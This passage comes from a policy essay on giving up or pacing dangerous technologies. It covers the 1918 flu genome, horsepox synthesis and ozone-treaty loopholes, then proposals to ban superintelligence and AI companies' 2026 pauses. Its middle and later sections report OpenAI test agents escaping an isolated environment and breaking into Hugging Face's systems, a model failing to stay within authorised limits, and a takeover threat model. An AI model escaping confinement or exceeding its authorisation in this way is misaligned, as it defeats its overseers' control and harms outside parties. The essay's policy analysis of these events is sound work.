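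Later evidence suggests the danger is somewhat smaller than it first seemed. In experiments on mice, vaccines against the related flu strain that spread worldwide in 2009 also protected against the 1918 virus, so many people probably have some immunity today. Nobody is known to have misused the genome in two decades, but this is weak evidence about the risk, because Kurzweil and Joy expected a disaster to be rare and enormous.

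Their compromise seems sensible, because only a limited number of laboratories could study the virus safely, and those were the ones that most needed the sequence. It would probably have delayed a leak rather than prevented one. If 500 scientists had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of leaking the sequence, the chance of a leak would be about 39% in the first year and 92% within five. Even a few years' delay could be valuable if people used the time to prepare a vaccine.

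In January 2018, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a paper in *PLOS ONE* describing how they had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed more than 300 million people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it. The smallpox genome was already public, and critics feared that the published method would help somebody use it to make the smallpox virus.

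Evans and his colleagues hoped that horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also argued that the experiment proved a virus of this kind could be recreated, which governments needed to know when planning their defences. A committee at the journal decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, found the benefits unconvincing because safer smallpox vaccines already existed.

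The critics had the stronger argument about the vaccine, but by 2018 there was less information left to protect than the dispute suggested. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and journalists reported it in 2017. The journal could still have withheld the method, but it was already public knowledge that the method worked, and an imitator could conclude from that alone that the effort was worth making. Objections would therefore have been most useful before the experiment.

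### How narrow limits fail

People often decide late which part of a technology to restrict. When the dispute over the 1918 virus began in 2005, five of the virus's eight gene segments were already public. Governments are also slow. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) describes how they discussed autonomous weapons for eight years and then barely agreed on ten more days of talks. Trager thought the most destructive technologies, such as widely available machines for printing DNA, might need rules before anyone develops them.

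Collingridge pointed out that early rules are based on little knowledge, and the history of missiles shows that waiting sometimes makes it easier to separate the dangerous part of a technology from the useful part. But waiting is a poor choice for anything that nobody could take back once it had spread.

The Foresight Institute's rule on replicators changed through redrafting, but the effect of an exemption can also change while its wording stays the same. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators expected this use to decline and only about 0.5% of the material to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. Together, these make emissions roughly 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed level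 and 0.5% had escaped. The study found that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

Other limits fail because people can reach the same result another way. A cap on enriched uranium doesn't restrict plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb, so the agreement with Iran needed separate rules for a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Better algorithms would gradually weaken the compute limits that Scher and colleagues proposed for AI. Chemists could develop a mirror organism through precursors that a ban on the finished organism wouldn't cover.

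Trager found the same weakness in the sale of synthetic DNA. Most suppliers voluntarily check their customers and screen orders for the sequences of known pathogens, but some do not. Screening by nine in ten suppliers would stop fewer than nine in ten attackers, because a determined attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen. It would still catch careless buyers and make an attack harder. To do much more, screening would have to be compulsory everywhere, so a narrow limit on what people may buy can require almost as much international agreement as a broad one.

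The Montreal Protocol's members have coped with failures like these partly because they expected to make mistakes. They meet every year, and a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for all members. Adding chemicals takes an amendment that each country must ratify, as they did with HFCs. They could still narrow the exemption for chemical factories in the same way.

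## Which kinds of AI have people proposed to forgo, and what has been forgone?

People proposed giving up intelligent machines long before anyone could build them. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, trace the idea to Samuel Butler, an English writer who in the 1860s wanted "war to the death" against machines before they could destroy humanity. Their survey describes two later versions of this idea, both concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

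People have proposed outlawing AGI and restricting computer hardware. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted researchers to stop, and cited Japan giving up guns and China withdrawing from seafaring in the 1400s as precedents. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that Japan went on to fight in the Second World War and that China now has a navy. Anthony Berglas proposed making new processors weaker and destroying existing ones, but later decided that nobody could restrict hardware effectively. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued, however, that governments could regulate fast chips because they come from a few expensive factories that nobody could build in secret.

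Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not viable. They knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had permanently given up, and saw no theoretical reason to expect it. They were right about the historical record, but their conclusion mainly concerns permanent bans, and several later proposals call for restrictions that would end when certain conditions were met. Branwen's point remains relevant because the draft agreement on superintelligence depends on it.

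The first proposal to get wide attention was much more modest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major laboratory did so. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, he argued, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This fits Bostrom's finding that a pause does the most good once researchers have a real system to examine. But the letter calling for that pause also asked laboratories to agree on shared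 safety rules and submit to outside auditors. Neither step required powerful models, and laboratories were still discussing outside auditors in 2026.

### Banning superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case for stopping work on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies train an AI until it behaves well rather than designing its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably have goals its makers didn't intend and would use the world's resources to pursue them, leaving none for people. They also think developers would get only one attempt, because the first serious failure would kill everybody. They want an international ban on the work, with monitoring of anyone who has more than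 about eight of the best chips of 2024.

The main disagreement is whether experience with weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that methods that work on a system people can switch off will fail on one they can't. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building the stronger system, though repeated failures with weaker ones would be evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

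The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It takes no position on how likely extinction is. According to an institute newsletter, almost 65,000 people signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

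The proposal is a moratorium, since it calls for a halt until stated conditions hold. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes it instead as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The halt could last a very long time, because the statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and people who share Yudkowsky's views might never agree. The ETC Group's demand that molecular manufacturing wait until society understood it had the same weakness.

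In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

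### Narrower proposals

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more selective limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he would forbid only systems that have all three. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, so both would remain legal. He would cap training at $10^{27}$ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties.

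This proposal would give up much of what AI companies are trying to sell, even though it looks fine-grained. Drexler and Phoenix could argue that free replicators had almost no good use, but a general, capable and autonomous system has an obvious use in doing people's jobs. Aguirre answers that specialised tools would still bring most of the benefits, such as new medicines. He may be right about medicine, but investors who expect AI to replace a large share of paid work would lose a great deal.

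Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proposed limiting only autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They ranked AI systems by how much control people give them. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between options, uses tools, and decides how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They found that the risks to people grow at each level, and wanted developers not to build systems at the highest level.

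MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The attack supports Mitchell's warning but also exposes a gap in her rule. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents, so it could have claimed that they were not fully autonomous, and they became so only when the confinement failed.

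In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, an ambitious deadline. They suggested examples, such as AI that controls nuclear weapons, impersonates people or copies itself without permission, but left the final list to governments. A year later President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

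The European Union already prohibits some narrow uses of AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, originally listed eight practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, guessing employees' emotions at work, and collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The article forbids selling or using AI for these purposes but exempts scientific research, and the act does not cover military systems. These prohibitions are examples of fine-grained relinquishment, but they protect people's rights and would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe.

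| Proposal or law | What it forbids | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence, and large unmonitored groups of chips | Uses of AI that bring superintelligence no closer | No set date |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | All other AI | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
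| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time the most advanced AI | Less advanced AI | Never for superintelligence |
| Aguirre, 2025 | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | AI that lacks at least one of these properties | No set date |
| Mitchell and colleagues, 2025 | Fully autonomous agents | Agents under human control | No set date |
| Call for red lines, 2025 | Whatever governments agree is unacceptable | Everything else | No set date |
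| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Listed practices | Research, and other uses under the act's other rules | No set date |

### Can a law define AGI?

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who thought regulation unlikely partly because nobody had found a clear division between AGI and narrower AI. Current definitions of superintelligence don't draw a clear line either. A system that outperformed every living person at 60 out of 100 cognitive tasks would count as superintelligent under the definition Hardin gives, AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, but not under the Statement's introduction, which refers to "essentially all" of them.

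The American bill is even vaguer. Its sponsors' press release describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The summary quoted by MeriTalk covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, which would forbid AGI as well as superintelligence, and perhaps some systems that already exist. Both versions also cover any system capable of overthrowing the government, a capability nobody can safely test.

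Common Dreams reports that President Trump ordered American officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake. An official American document about super intelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI.

A standard test could make the line more precise. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models against a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. A legislature could forbid any system that scores above 90%, but equal weights make little sense for judging danger, because a system that was superhuman at hacking but had no long-term memory might stay below the limit. A developer would also learn the score only after training the forbidden system, and could train it to do badly on the test.

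OpenAI and Microsoft faced the problem of defining AGI in a contract that changed some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached it. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had done so. Governments could also rely on expert judgment, as drug regulators do when they decide whether a drug is safe and effective without a formula for either. AGI is probably defined well enough for a law that requires developers to get permission before large projects, but it's much too vague for one that sends people to prison because their model turned out more capable than they expected.

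A law can also restrict what developers do with AI instead of how capable it is. The most discussed example is restricting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists Amodei's November 2026 proposals, including a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already waits 14 days before using new frontier models in research on future models, except for safety work. The article also reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

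The comparison is apt because a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. The table shows how many generations of models could follow one another in a year if each needed help from the one before.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

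With a 90-day wait, even developers who could build a model in a week would produce fewer than four generations a year. The rule does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and older models could keep doing research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, objected that the proposals would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full self-improvement. Still, an inspector can check whether a developer waited 90 days much more easily than how intelligent a model is.

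### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that drastic limits are needed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect that after a method is invented, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them will remain slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give society time to notice and correct problems.

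They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can be very capable without being able to do much harm if people limit its access and check its work. They prefer resilience, such as better computer security, to keeping AI in a few hands, which would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone exposed if one of those few failed. In a later essay, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no particular level of capability would suddenly change the economy. If they are right, any threshold for a ban on AGI would be arbitrary.

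Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption is persuasive, but it mostly concerns products. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that people can correct mistakes only while they still have control.

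### Fear of China, and what the public wants

A more common objection is that a halt would let China win. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

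This is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but the Statement, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the Sanders bill all seek or allow international limits. Roussel and colleagues add that a state might stop out of self-interest if it were afraid enough of losing control. In his newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests asking anyone who makes the objection whether they would support a pause that included every relevant country.

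In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A worldwide pause would remove only the first reason, so he might oppose a pause even if China joined.

Amodei also wants talks with China alongside tighter limits on the chips it can buy. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The chip limits might well lengthen the American lead and make slowing down safer, but they give China a reason to distrust an invitation to slow down together.

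The American public seems to favour restraint more than either government does. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier polling in which about 60% supported the six-month pause, and a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

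The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation. Someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first, so 64% is the fairer number. But that figure comes from a campaign's own poll, on a subject many people have thought little about. The poll did not measure opinion in China, and respondents did not have to give up anything by agreeing.

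### What AI companies have done

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this commitment in February. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom argued that a leading developer can pause by using up its lead, but Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore seldom have the lead that the new policy requires for a pause.

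That July, employees of the leading companies appealed to the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that work. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

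Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed it, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and DeepMind. Soares thought the letter was far too mild. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately.

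The attack on Hugging Face, which became public that month, led OpenAI to halt or delay some of its work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that in September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involve tools, until it had better safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

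In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the world's governments would then coordinate. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

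Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to stop building anything.

Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". If American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The delay did not slow the whole industry, as Google had released four models in its Gemini 4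 series since mid-October.

| Action | What stopped | For how long | Relinquishment or delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing | | Neither |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Delay |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | Delay |
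| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release of one model | No date given | Possibly relinquishment of one product |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | | Neither |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks | Delay |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until it could detect misuse better | Delay |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Use of a new frontier model to develop its successors | 14 days for each model | Delay |

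None of these companies has given up a kind of AI. OpenAI came closest when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it gave up only the release. It kept the model and could release a safer successor. Governments also imposed some delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays were not voluntary, but they show that the US government can stop a model when it wants to.

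The pauses still have some value, because they slow the companies down in a close race and are better evidence of concern than signatures. But a company that sets its own conditions can also decide that it has met them. In his later newsletter, Mowshowitz reported that outside evaluators were not getting all the access the companies had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a pause has achieved its purpose.

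Critics disagree about what should replace these voluntary measures. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, feared that Amodei's plan would give regulators too much power and help established companies shut out competitors. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project feared that regulators would approve dangerous models because nobody can reliably judge what a model might do. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked most of the plan but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it. He said the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make passing stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock wants somebody to write the bill that Amodei's essay describes, so that Anthropic has to support or oppose it publicly.
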